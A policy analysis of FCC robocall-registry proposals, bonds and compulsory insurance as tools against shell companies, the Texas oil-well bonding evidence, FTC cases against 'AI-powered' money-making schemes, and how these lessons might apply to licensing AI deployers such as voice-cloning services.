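Carriers already have a general duty to know their customers, but no FCC rule lists the steps they must take. In April the FCC asked whether to require carriers to collect a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second phone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume callers would also have to state what the service is for and which IP address they will call from. The FCC also asked whether to reject post office boxes, virtual offices and mail-forwarding services as addresses, since bad actors often use them to hide.

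The May proposal would extend know-your-customer duties to each carrier's upstream providers, the companies that send it traffic. ("Upstream" in telephone rules means nearer to the caller, though writers on AI policy often use it for the company that made and supplies the model.) A carrier would have to collect and verify detailed information about each upstream provider, check that the provider follows FCC rules, monitor its traffic, and cut it off if it is a likely source of illegal calls. At present, carriers need only take reasonable and effective steps against upstream providers that send a high volume of illegal traffic.

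Under both proposals, a carrier that neglected its checks would face a base penalty of $2,500 for each resulting call. At that rate, the FCC's proposed fine for Lingo would have been $5 million instead of $2 million. The increase would do little to deter a shell company, which can't pay either amount, but it would give an established carrier a much stronger reason to turn the shell company away.

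In July's notice, which deals directly with companies that return, the FCC proposes that a filing should count only after its staff have accepted and published it. Staff could then hold a suspicious filing as "pending", and carriers could not take calls from that company in the meantime. To find such filings, staff might search for an address, phone number, email address or named individual that also appears in a removed provider's filing. They might also look for robocall plans that nearly match those of supposedly unrelated companies. Numeracle, a company that helps businesses verify their calls, told the FCC that AI could reveal links that a quick reading would miss.

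The FCC has only asked questions about two stronger measures. Under the first, it would presume that a new filing is an evasion if the company shares owners or controllers with a removed provider, unless the company proves otherwise. Under the second, it would bar individuals from owning, managing or filing for any listed provider. It suggested bars of one, three or five years, or permanent bars for serious cases, and asked whether they should cover consultants who prepare false filings for several companies.

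In 2023 the FCC declined to impose a broader ban on the individuals behind offending companies because it had received little evidence on the question and worried about harming other businesses where those people worked. It promised to reconsider if repeat offences increased, and it now says its experience shows a greater risk of people returning through related companies.

Barring individuals seems the right approach to a firm like One Owl, because the bar still applies to them if they dissolve the company and start another. But its effectiveness depends on how well regulators check who is behind each company. Key participants in the network that the FCC fined almost $300 million in 2023 were already under lifetime telemarketing bans. The FCC is considering whether to require each provider to submit copies of identity documents for the people who run it and the names of everyone who owns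 at least 10% of it. A barred owner could still put a friend's name on the form, and such fronts are harder to detect in states that allow anonymous company formation.

Another part of the July notice would use the database to collect money by requiring removed providers to pay any court-ordered fines before returning. The FCC also asked whether new filers should provide a letter of credit or a bond.

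None of the three proposals appears to have become a rule by early December 2026. In November the FCC adopted a related measure, under which internet phone companies will need new national security certifications and face stricter authorization before they can get US phone numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from getting numbers directly, according to Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. In March the FCC (2026) had proposed extending certification to companies that get numbers indirectly. This matters because a company that fails to get numbers from the official administrator may be able to evade the rules by getting them from a reseller.

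### Mistakes, costs and the number of illegal calls

Stricter screening will catch some honest companies. An honest provider may share an office building or software vendor with a removed company, or have a similar name. It may also have bought a removed company's equipment in a genuine sale and inherited its customers. The FCC raised these possibilities and asked whether automatic rejection should apply only to close matches, such as the same principals or contact details.

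Removal already produces some hard cases. In March 2026 the FCC provisionally reinstated 35 providers, about 3% of the 1,203 in the August 2025 mass removal, under the same case number. It told them to correct their remaining deficiencies or face removal again, so it had not simply removed them by mistake. But at least some of them presumably had real customers and a business they wanted to keep, and seven months without access to the phone network is a heavy penalty for an incomplete form.

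When a phone company loses its listing, its customers suffer too. A clinic or shop may not find out until its calls stop going through. The FCC proposes making providers warn their customers, but it has not settled how much time customers should get to switch, and a longer period would also give illegal callers more time.

Wrongly delaying an honest newcomer's filing does less damage than wrongly removing an existing provider, because the newcomer loses some weeks of business while the existing provider may lose all its customers. This is a good reason for the FCC to do more of its checking before it accepts a new filing, provided it can do so quickly. The FCC has asked whether it should face a deadline for deciding on pending filings. Without one, a small company could wait indefinitely while its larger competitors kept operating.

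The FCC thinks that companies acting in good faith already have most of the information it would require. That may be true of corporate records, but checking every customer and every upstream provider takes staff. WISPA, a trade association for small internet providers, has raised concerns about the burden with the FCC, and the FCC has asked whether carriers whose customers make few calls could do less. Another industry group suggested letting a carrier rely on checks that another company had already done. The FCC declined for now, because this could create a loophole and might be no easier than repeating the checks.

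The agency would also have more work. Analysts and lawyers have to review each of the 11,000 filings, and companies keep updating them. The FCC has approved a $100 fee for each new filing and annual renewal, but it had not taken effect as of July. At the database's current size, the fee would raise about $1.1 million a year, which would go to the Treasury unless Congress decided otherwise.

It is much harder to say whether any of this has reduced illegal calls. The best sign of a decline is the drop in robocall complaints to the FTC, from about 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 1.1 million in 2024. The database opened during that period, but the requirement to sign caller ID also took effect then, and phone companies were blocking more calls. The mass removals of August 2025 came too late to explain the drop. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, since people may get tired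 of reporting.

The July notice does not estimate how much removals have reduced illegal calls. In it, the FCC asks the public how to measure the effect of the new proposals and separate it from that of other efforts. Estimates of the harm are also uncertain. The FCC has cited $850 million a year in losses from calling scams and a survey-based figure of $68 billion for scams of every kind in 2025. Neither figure can show whether removing a particular provider stopped its callers or sent them to another one.

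The removals have clearly made it riskier for a carrier to deal with the companies on the FCC's list. It is uncertain whether they have done much to hinder the people behind those companies, and One Owl's history gives some reason to doubt it.

### What a register of AI deployers would need

A government could require AI deployers to register, name their owners and describe their safeguards. Honest businesses would probably comply, but a company that sells cloned voices to fraudsters could ignore the requirement.

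The phone registry has force because the law forbids carriers from dealing with unlisted companies. An AI registry would need the same rule for at least one supplier that deployers depend on. For example, the law could forbid model providers from selling access to unlisted businesses, or cloud hosts from running those businesses' software. Suppliers would also need to face a penalty for breaking the rule. In April 2026 the FCC proposed fining a carrier, Voxbeam, for passing on calls from an unlisted foreign provider. Without such enforcement, some suppliers would probably keep serving unlisted customers for the revenue.

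Foreign phone companies are unusually easy to shut out, because a call to an American number has to end on a network that the FCC regulates, wherever it began. The agency can order domestic carriers to refuse a foreign provider's calls. But a fake image or a fraudulent message can reach its victim over the open internet without passing through any comparable company. A deployer that loses its account with one model provider may find another abroad, or download an open-weight model and need no provider.

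The register would also have to be small enough to manage. The FCC struggles to review 11,000 filings from a single industry, and it is still clarifying which businesses count as phone companies. Deployers of AI could include almost any business, from a hospital to a hairdresser with a booking assistant, and listing them all would make the few dangerous ones hard to find. A narrower register might cover only services that clone voices for calling campaigns, for instance. Carriers already have to check one list before accepting traffic from another phone company. They could check this register before accepting a calling service as a customer, and refuse any service that isn't on it.

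Even a narrow register would have the problem of companies returning under new names. It would need to verify owners before listing a business, keep the records of removed businesses visible to suppliers, and make a second entry cost much more than $2,000. It would also need some equivalent of traceback, so that an investigator with only a recording could identify which listed business produced it. Phone companies keep records of who handed them each call, but no such record exists for a cloned voice unless the model provider marks the audio or logs what its customers generate.

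## Money posted in advance: bonds, letters of credit and compulsory insurance

A phone company that the FCC removes from the robocall registry can return under a new name for about $2,000, and it may leave no assets for the government or its victims to collect. A regulator can address both problems by requiring a business, before it starts operating, to put up its own money or have a bank, insurer or surety company promise to pay in its place.

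### Who pays whom

A surety bond involves the business, the authority that requires the bond, and the surety that issues it. The business pays the surety a yearly premium, a small share of the bond's amount. If the business breaks the rules the bond covers, the surety pays the authority or the victims up to that amount. The surety then tries to recover the money from the business or from anyone who guaranteed the debt, so a bond resembles a loan guarantee more than an insurance policy.

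A surety that expects repayment needs to know whom it can pursue. Sureties typically ask for identifying information and check the applicant's credit score and the firm's finances, according to comments that the National Consumer Law Center and seven other consumer groups filed with the FCC in May 2026. Premiums for telemarketing bonds usually run from 1% to 10% of the bond amount, and weak applicants may also have to post collateral.

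A letter of credit is a bank's commitment to pay a named party a fixed sum on demand when stated conditions are met. The bank then recovers the money from its customer, so it examines the customer's finances, and anti-money-laundering rules require it to verify the customer's identity. An established company may get one without setting aside cash, but a new company may have to deposit the full amount with the bank. In that case it might as well use a certificate of deposit, which puts the company's own money under the regulator's control and lets it keep the interest.

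A liability insurer pays the victims and ordinarily cannot recover the money from a policyholder who complied with the policy. It protects itself through the premium and its power to inspect the business, set conditions and refuse cover.

| Arrangement | Who pays the claim | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or certificate of deposit | The firm, from its deposit | The firm |
| Letter of credit | The bank | The firm, if the bank can recover |
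| Surety bond | The surety | The firm and its guarantors, if the surety can recover |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of the premiums it collects |

Under all four arrangements, the owners cannot spend the money before a case ends, and it can remain available after the company dissolves. Claimants still have to find out which company harmed them, but a default judgment that would otherwise be worthless can then be enough to get them paid.

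### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

In the 2005 article, Shavell compares two rules. A minimum asset requirement bars people with less than a set amount of wealth from carrying on a risky activity. Compulsory insurance lets them take part if they buy cover for the shortfall. Shavell assumes that the state can see how much people own but not how careful they are.

An asset minimum keeps out the people who would take the least care, but it also keeps out some whose activity is worth more than the harm it would cause. Shavell shows that some minimum is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The best minimum is always below the full harm, because someone whose assets almost cover the harm already behaves almost ideally. Setting the minimum slightly lower therefore lets in useful participants and adds very little harm.

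Insurance excludes fewer people because a premium is much smaller than the sum insured. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15, so only those who gain 15 should take part. If participants must have assets of at least 50, they face an expected liability of at least 5, which discourages the people who gain 5. But the requirement also bars everyone who owns less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 costs 10, so it discourages the same people but bars only those who cannot pay 10.

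If insurers can see how careful each customer is, careful customers also pay lower premiums. A person with $100,000 who might cause $1,000,000 of harm saves $100 in expected liability by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover, the same reduction would save $500 in premiums. Shavell proves that in this situation the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset minimum.

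This may not hold if insurers cannot observe how careful people are, because careful and careless people then pay the same premium, and paying it leaves them with less to lose. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with assets of 50 will spend 2.49 to reduce the risk from 15% to 10%, because that lowers their expected loss by 2.50. If the law makes this person pay a premium of about 3.7 for insurance, they have only about 46.3 left to lose. The precaution would then lower their expected loss by about 2.3, which is less than it costs, so they stop taking it.

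Unlike the individuals in the model, businesses make their gains in money, which they can borrow against to pay a premium. Shavell concludes that a premium should not keep out a worthwhile firm and that compulsory cover for the full harm is desirable, provided that insurers can observe care. Lenders may be less willing to lend to a new deployer than this assumes. Security requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, who will pay less for a risky product if they know about the risk. That exception matters little for cloned-voice calls, because the victims are mostly strangers.

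The case for excluding poor firms may be stronger when precautions reduce the size of the harm. Kim and Koh (2019) adapt the model to such precautions in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and find that a complete ban on judgment-proof participants can be the best policy. One such precaution is a cap on the number of calls a customer can place, which a firm with few assets has little reason to adopt.

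### How much security would change a firm's behaviour

The voice-cloning firm in the earlier example has $100,000. Assuming collection is certain, it needs $750,000 at stake to justify a $60,000 precaution that cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. An asset minimum of $750,000 would exclude the firm, but a bond could supply the missing $650,000 for $6,500 to $65,000 a year, if the annual premium were 1% to 10%.

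But the bond makes the firm more careful only if someone at the firm loses money when the surety pays. Suppose the surety charges a flat 5%, or $32,500, and the owners have no other property. The firm then has $67,500 left to lose, so the precaution saves it $5,400, compared with $8,000 without the bond. Victims could collect $650,000 more, but the firm would have even less reason to prevent the harm.

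One solution is to let the surety recover from the owners. If an owner with enough property has guaranteed the bond, the firm and its owner together have $750,000 at stake and the precaution breaks even. A surety that knows the owners have nothing should expect to lose $65,000 on a careless firm (10% of $650,000), so it would have to charge at least that much or refuse to issue the bond.

The other solution is a premium that depends on the firm's conduct. An insurer that could see whether the firm had taken the precaution, and charged only for expected claims, would want $65,000 for $650,000 of cover without the precaution and $13,000 with it. The firm would save $52,000 in premiums and $8,000 on its own exposure, which together exactly pay for the precaution. (This leaves aside the fact that premiums reduce the firm's own assets. Shavell's rule deals with that by requiring enough extra cover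 to make up the difference.)

Such a premium would also improve the firm's decision about whether to launch the service. Without insurance, the firm would launch the careless version if it brought in more than $10,000. Insurance would raise that threshold to $75,000, whether or not the firm took the precaution, which is much closer to the $100,000 that a carefully run service costs society.

A $100,000 bond is too small to produce either effect. Even if the owners had to repay all of it, the firm would have only $200,000 at stake and would save $16,000 by taking the precaution. A bond of this size works mainly by screening out people who will not identify themselves to a surety. The screening may not be thorough, since a premium of $1,000 to $10,000 a year does not pay for much investigation.

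Security also does little about harm that nobody can trace to the firm, because the firm then keeps its deposit and the surety pays nothing.

### Security for telemarketers and phone companies

More than twenty American states require some form of telemarketing bond, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The amount is $10,000 in Texas, $50,000 in Florida and $100,000 in California. At the usual rates, a surety would charge only $100 to $1,000 a year for the Texas bond.

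These bonds have produced some money for victims. The FTC and Florida's attorney general sued several companies and their owners over false promises to lower people's credit card interest rates. The owners settled for $425,000, and the court entered a default judgment against the companies. The orders allowed the authorities to claim on the companies' telemarketing bonds, and consumers eventually received more than $557,000. Most of the extra $132,000 came from the bonds, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The owners' money still made up about three-quarters of the total, so the bonds were a useful supplement to pursuing the owners.

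Even a $50,000 bond that paid out on default judgments would have covered the $22,500 that Steve Kramer refused to pay the New Hampshire voters who sued him, but it would have covered less than 1% of his $6 million fine. Telemarketing bonds concern sales calls, however, so a law would have to explicitly require bonds for political calls.

In its July 2026 notice on the robocall registry, the FCC asks whether phone companies should have to provide a letter of credit when they file. It expects banks to screen out some bad actors and thinks the requirement could discourage others from applying. A company that returned under a new name would need a new letter of credit. The letter of credit would also make fines easier to collect, though only after a court has ordered payment.

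The FCC has not proposed an amount. It asks whether the sum should depend on a company's size, traffic or revenue, and whether the rule should apply only to foreign companies or new filers. It also suggests a waiver for companies that have operated for three years. The waiver would save many honest firms the expense, but it could give scammers a reason to buy older companies or keep some in reserve, as the FCC already suspects some do with placeholder filings. Requiring proof of real customers over those three years would make the waiver harder to abuse.

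The FCC is seeking comment on alternatives that include surety bonds and audited accounts. It introduced bonds for satellite licences in 2003 to discourage speculative applications. In 2015 it set a $500,000 satellite bond and refused to accept letters of credit instead, because a licensee's bankruptcy might prevent the FCC from drawing on them. The same concern is probably why any letter of credit for the robocall registry would have to come with a lawyer's opinion on bankruptcy.

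The FCC had already asked about bonds in March 2026, in a notice on moving call centres back to the United States. In response, the National Consumer Law Center recommended at least $250,000 of security, and perhaps as much as $1,000,000 for companies that appear in many traceback requests, ignore them or answer them falsely. The median loss from a scam call is $1,500, so $250,000 would cover the losses of about 167 typical victims. Under the Center's plan, both regulators and victims could claim on the security, and a default judgment would be sufficient proof.

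At the usual premiums, a $250,000 bond would cost between $2,500 and $25,000 a year. With the $2,000 package for setting up a phone company, returning would cost between $4,500 and $27,000. The higher figure might deter a small operation, but a successful scam could recover either sum quickly. The surety's questions would probably be a bigger obstacle, especially if an earlier surety had paid out and was pursuing the same owners.

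The National Consumer Law Center argues that the FCC could in effect outsource its vetting to sureties at little or no public cost. This is attractive for an agency that struggles to review 11,000 filings. But sureties mainly check whether they will be repaid, and they may be satisfied by a dishonest applicant with good credit and enough collateral, or by a respectable front person who does not understand what the company will do.

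Small carriers are likely to object to the cost, as their trade association, WISPA, already has to the cost of customer checks. A new carrier with little credit history could face the highest premiums or have to tie up cash it needs for equipment. The National Consumer Law Center replies that bonds of $100,000 are already common, that companies with a good reason could ask for a waiver, and that the FCC might exempt rural carriers in certain federal programmes that already audit them. Telemarketing bonds are weaker evidence of what a $1,000,000 bond would cost a company with no record.

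Oil producers have made the same complaint in more detail. *Direct Testimony of Trevor Gilstrap* (2025) opposes a New Mexico proposal to raise the security for oil wells to as much as $150,000 each. An operator with 150 wells would need bonds of about $22.5 million, which would cost roughly $560,000 to $790,000 a year at the premiums of 2.5% to 3.5% that Gilstrap considers typical. The surety would probably want collateral too. Gilstrap had an interest in the outcome, but the worry about collateral is reasonable, because having to post it is hardest on small firms with little spare cash.

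### What happened when Texas required security from oil producers

Some of the best evidence on how a security requirement changes an industry comes from Texas oil producers, though it applies to phone companies and AI only by analogy. A producer that goes bankrupt may leave behind unplugged "orphan" wells, which can leak into groundwater. In 2001 Texas passed a law that extended security requirements to all producers, making it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

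The Texas Statutes set a blanket bond at $25,000 for an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more. Producers may use a bond, a letter of credit or cash, and any surety must be registered in the state, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions*.

The rule took effect in March 2002, and each producer had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers already under the rule with the output of similar producers still waiting for renewal. The results below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

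| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of all producers leaving the industry in a year | Up by about 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Share of the smallest fifth leaving | From 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002 |
| Share of the largest fifth leaving | From 7.0% in 2001 to 7.1% in 2002 |
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing producers | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
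| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The producers that left were therefore mostly small. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers assessed each driller's safety history and ability to pay for environmental damage, and the small drillers with the worst environmental records left altogether. So the price of security depended partly on conduct, as it should in theory.

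Many of the departing firms' wells stayed in use. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 12.8% of the high-quality leases were transferred in the year the rule took effect, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Production by the smallest 80% of firms fell by only about 5%. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but its harms may have outweighed its benefits.

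Boomhower found similar results for exits and orphan wells when using Louisiana as a comparison, so industry-wide events do not seem to explain these effects. Other Texas rule changes at the time were mostly procedural. The blowout figures are weaker evidence about small firms because about half the records lack the permit number needed to match them reliably to a producer.

Boomhower also checked whether related companies were distorting the results. State records linked 1,175 of the 10,489 producers to at least one other, and treating each linked group as a single firm made little difference. This suggests that most exits were not owners changing a company's name, although the check would miss owners who concealed the connection.

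The improvements are surprisingly large for such small bonds. A producer with 99 wells had to post only $50,000, or about $505 a well. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from an orphan well at $119,900, mostly from contaminated groundwater, but cautions that the figure depends on strong assumptions. Screening could explain why such small bonds had so much effect, since a firm that cannot get a bond has to leave, however small the bond is.

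The same small bonds left Texas with much of the bill for the wells that firms did abandon. In 2015 they covered only one-sixth of the state's clean-up costs, the Pulitzer Center (2021) reported. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that 11 of them required bonds too small to pay for plugging an average orphan well. A bonding requirement can therefore improve an industry considerably and still fall far short of compensating everyone.

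The Texas law also burdened honest small firms. Supporters of a 2003 bill to repeal parts of it argued that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price, and that prices had risen further since the September 11 attacks. The House Research Organization, which analyses bills for the Texas House, reported that the bill would let producers with a good record pay a lower annual fee instead of posting a bond. This would help careful firms but leave no bond to draw on if one of them later failed.

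A deployer of AI is harder to control than an oil producer. A well stays where it is, and its owner can often sell it to a better firm. Texas can also claim an insolvent producer's assets ahead of secured lenders, so owners cannot shield all their assets by pledging them to a bank. A voice-cloning service may own almost nothing, and its operators can move abroad in a day, so the Texas results probably overstate what the same rule would achieve against such a service.

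### Moving dangerous work into small companies

Security requirements must also deal with larger businesses that place their riskiest work in companies with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined the incentive to do this in industries where workers fall ill many years after exposure, when a small company may no longer exist. In a later account of this work, they link changes in liability rules to a substantial rise in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors.

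Research on toxic spills is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states with different liability laws and finds that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number did not necessarily grow. So liability can still be quite effective even when some firms are partly sheltered from it.

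The evidence that parent companies respond to their own liability is clearer. *The Limits of Limited Liability* examines the effects of the Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision, which gave some parent companies better protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose 5.9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls, not because they produced more. The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2019), and in plants whose parents were close to financial distress.

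If a licensing law based an AI deployer's security on the size of the company, a large business could post less by moving a dangerous service into a small subsidiary. Basing the security on the harm the service could do would remove that advantage. The Texas schedule does this crudely by counting wells. For a calling service, the equivalent might be the number of calls it can place.

### What insurance could cover in AI

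Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to insure against catastrophic losses, which policies typically exclude. The law would encourage the formation of a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own). A developer could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks, presumably because the developer would still be carrying the risk itself.

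The proposal depends on insurers preventing more harm than their cover encourages. Trout lists several ways they can prevent harm, such as adjusting premiums to risk, monitoring customers, making them pay part of each loss and refusing claims after gross negligence. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by complying only superficially or hiding information.

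A mandate for every small deployer would cover thousands of firms and mostly routine losses. Trout recommends a very different mandate and considers a broad, shallow one the worse option. Shavell's model assumes insurers have no administrative costs, but an insurer that collected $13,000 a year from the voice-cloning firm could easily spend much of it inspecting the firm's customer checks. Standard tests and automatic access to the firm's logs might reduce that cost.

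Liability insurers ordinarily refuse to pay for harm that a policyholder intended, and Shavell notes that firms cannot buy insurance against criminal fines or certain civil penalties. A policy might therefore pay if a voice-cloning firm carelessly sold its service to a fraudster, but not if the firm ran the fraud itself.

A surety bond can pay in both cases, as the Florida bonds did for the victims of the credit card scheme. A legislature could instead make insurers pay the victims of deliberate harm and then recover the money from the owners, but the policy would work much like a bond. Bonds therefore seem better for services that fraudsters are likely to run, and insurance for businesses whose main fault is likely to be carelessness.

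### A deployer's licence with financial security

These precedents suggest that a licence for a narrow group of deployers, such as services that clone voices for calling campaigns, would need to require applicants to name their owners and provide a bond or letter of credit from a domestic institution before opening. At least one owner with reachable property would have to guarantee the bond, because otherwise the firm might be no more careful than before.

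Setting the amount would be difficult. At $500 a call under federal telephone law, Kramer's campaign could in theory have led to almost $4.8 million in damages, before any tripling. Few small firms could get a bond of that size. The regulator could instead cap calls according to the security posted, so that a firm with $250,000 could have no more than 500 calls still open to claims at any time. That limit is probably too strict for any commercial service. A workable rule would have to require security for only part of the possible harm, and would allow more calls to firms with a good record or an insurer that monitors them.

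The security would also have to outlast the firm. The government has five years from an FCC order to sue for an unpaid fine, and a bond that ended when the company closed would be gone long before then. The licence could require the security to cover all calls made while the licence was in force, even if the claim came years later. This would raise the premium, because the surety could face claims for longer and might have to look for owners who had moved away.

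Victims and regulators should both be able to claim against the bond, and a default judgment should be enough to collect, since the owners of a vanished company are unlikely to appear in court. The law would need a way to divide the money when claims exceeded the bond. Otherwise a government fine could use up the bond before any victim had won a case.

A surety may want to cancel the bond when it discovers that a firm is misbehaving. It should have to tell the regulator first and remain liable for earlier calls. The firm's licence would then lapse unless it found another surety, and the public register would show the change at once. Carriers and model providers that had a legal duty to check the register could cut off the firm that day, before anyone had proved a claim against it.

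## Shell and successor companies: reaching the people behind them

A bond helps only if the business posted one before it began. If it didn't, and has little left in its own name, regulators and victims have to find the people who ran it and whatever money they took out. The FTC has been doing this since 2023 in cases against people who sold money-making schemes as "AI-powered".

Most of these cases concern false claims about AI more than harm done by an AI system. Customers paid for online shops that were supposed to earn them an income, and they would have lost their money even if nobody had mentioned AI. The FTC's methods are still relevant by analogy, because the sellers used several companies at once, changed names and allegedly spent the money quickly, as a short-lived deployer might. The FTC (2024) announced five actions together in September 2024, including those against Ascend and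 FBA Machine, as a crackdown on "AI hype" and on AI tools that could deceive people.

### Ascend: a freeze before the owners knew

Ascend charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open shops on sites such as Amazon and Walmart, and promised that its AI tools would bring in thousands of dollars a month. The FTC alleged that Ascend took at least $25 million, and listed eight names it had done business under, including Accelerated eCom Ventures and Ethix Capital by Ascend.

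On September 9, 2024, the FTC sued five Ascend companies and their founders, William Basta and Jeremy Leung. It filed the case under seal so the defendants would not learn of it. Four days later, a judge froze the assets of the companies and both founders, appointed a temporary receiver to take over the companies, and let the FTC into their offices.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Minute Order Granting Plaintiff's Ex Parte Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), the FTC had to show that Ascend's assets would likely disappear without a freeze. It had evidence that customers' payments moved quickly from Ascend's accounts to the founders' own instead of being spent on the shops. Issuing an order without warning the defendants requires further evidence, usually that they would disregard a court order before a hearing could take place.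 Ascend had agreed to preserve its records for a lawyer representing 31 customers, but then moved its customer messages off Slack, and the customers lost access to them. It had also failed to defend at least one customer's lawsuit.

The FTC did not have to prove irreparable harm to get the freeze. A private plaintiff, such as the victim of a voice-clone scam, would ordinarily have to prove it to get the same freeze, and would have to pay a lawyer to do so.

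In June 2025 the defendants agreed to a $25 million judgment, without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) required banks and payment firms to hand over accounts in the names of eight companies that the FTC had not sued, including Sir Buster Inc., Lodge Store LLC and Bunnie Management Fzco. Basta also had to sell a Florida house that belonged on paper to another company, which he alone owned. A judgment against the five Ascend companies would not have directly reached any of this property.

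The order suspends the rest of the judgment against the two founders once the defendants have handed everything over. The suspension depends on the accuracy of the sworn financial statements the founders gave the FTC. If a court finds that either founder hid an asset or misstated its value, that person immediately owes the full $25 million, less anything already paid, plus interest. The order also lets the FTC treat its allegations as proven if a founder files for bankruptcy, which makes the debt much harder to discharge.

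### What the FTC recovered

FBA Machine, formerly Passive Scaling, sold a similar service. The FTC sued nine companies and their owner, Bratislav Rozenfeld, in June 2024, and a court froze their accounts and appointed a receiver. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* imposed a judgment of $15,768,702. The order also required six financial firms to turn over frozen funds and allowed the receiver to sell a property in Pompano Beach. The FTC gets only what is left from that sale after the mortgage lenders and the receiver are paid.

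Air AI sold access cards and licences for its AI service, allegedly with false promises about earnings and refunds. The FTC (2025) sued the company, five related companies and their three owners in August 2025. The defendants settled in March 2026 for $18 million, but the FTC suspended nearly all of it because they could not pay, and they had to pay only $50,000, about 0.28% of the judgment.

| Case | Judgment | What the defendants gave up |
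|---|---|---|
| Ascend | $25,000,000 | Frozen accounts, company assets and proceeds from two houses; no total announced |
| FBA Machine | $15,768,702 | Frozen accounts and proceeds from one property; no total announced |
| Air AI | $18,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Automators AI | $21,765,903 | Assets worth "millions", according to the FTC |
| Ecom Genie | Nearly $14,000,000 | About $1.7 million in cash, an interest in Canadian real estate and other property worth over $300,000 |
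| DK Automation | Nearly $53,000,000 | $2.8 million, which the FTC refunded to customers |

The last two cases involved similar e-commerce schemes, though AI was not central to them. The FTC (2025) described the Ecom Genie settlement as partly suspended for inability to pay. DK Automation is useful because the amount that reached victims is public. The FTC sent the $2.8 million to 890 people, an average of about $3,100 each. These refunds came to about 5% of the judgment reported in Law Street Media's *FTC Settles Consumer Deception Allegations with Amazon Business Program Seller DK Automation*.

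These judgments roughly match what customers paid, and the owners will have spent part of that on advertising, staff and stock. A low recovery therefore does not prove that they hid the rest, but it does limit deterrence. In the earlier worked example, an owner who expected to lose only $50,000 would spend no more than $4,000 on the precaution, even if the penalty were certain.

Suspending a judgment can also favour owners who spend quickly. In the Automators AI case, McGraw Hill's *FTC Alleges Amazon AI Scammers Blew Millions on Lake Como Wedding* (2023) reported that two brothers allegedly spent millions on luxury cars, holidays and a wedding in Italy. Money spent on a wedding cannot be recovered. The FTC could refuse to suspend the judgment and pursue the full sum for years, but it would probably recover little more, and its lawyers would have less time for other cases. Freezing assets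 early seems better, because it stops the spending while there is still money to recover.

The FTC can seek refunds only in some cases. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had usually relied on allowed injunctions but not repayment. The FTC now mostly uses another provision, which lets a court order refunds when a business has broken certain consumer protection laws or FTC rules. The sellers of online shops had allegedly broken a rule on business opportunities. If a deployer caused harm that none of these laws or rules covered, it would be much harder for the FTC to make it pay, even if the agency found its bank account quickly.

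### Liability for one's own acts

The most direct route to an owner goes around the company altogether, because limited liability does not cover an owner's own wrongs.

In an FTC case, a court can issue an injunction against anyone who took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. To make that person pay, the FTC must also prove knowledge, which includes reckless indifference to the truth. The FTC can usually prove knowledge if the person approved the advertising and controlled the bank account, but this is harder if the person stays off the paperwork and gives instructions through an employee.

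The test also suits fraud better than carelessness. The owner of a voice-cloning service who ignored fifty complaints about scam calls might well count as recklessly indifferent, but one who merely failed to set up proper customer checks probably would not. Ordinary negligence law could cover some careless owners, but a victim would have to show that the owner personally owed a duty of care, and courts often place that duty on the company alone.

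Under a related doctrine, a court can treat companies that share owners, offices, websites and money as a common enterprise and hold each one responsible for what the others did. The FTC made this argument about Ascend. The doctrine removes much of the benefit of dividing a business among shells, but it does not by itself make the owners pay.

### Piercing the corporate veil

A creditor who cannot show that an owner personally did anything wrong may ask a court to disregard the company. In California, the creditor must show that the owner and the company had no real separate existence, and that treating them as separate would be unjust. Courts consider whether the owner mixed personal and company money, ignored company formalities or gave the company too little capital for its business. Delaware's courts are stricter and generally look for a sham company that the owner used for fraud or a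 similar injustice.

English law is even stricter about piercing the corporate veil. In *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013), the Supreme Court limited piercing to cases where someone deliberately uses a company to evade a legal obligation they already have. This rule would rarely cover a new company that harms strangers with an AI tool, because its owner owed the victims nothing before the harm.

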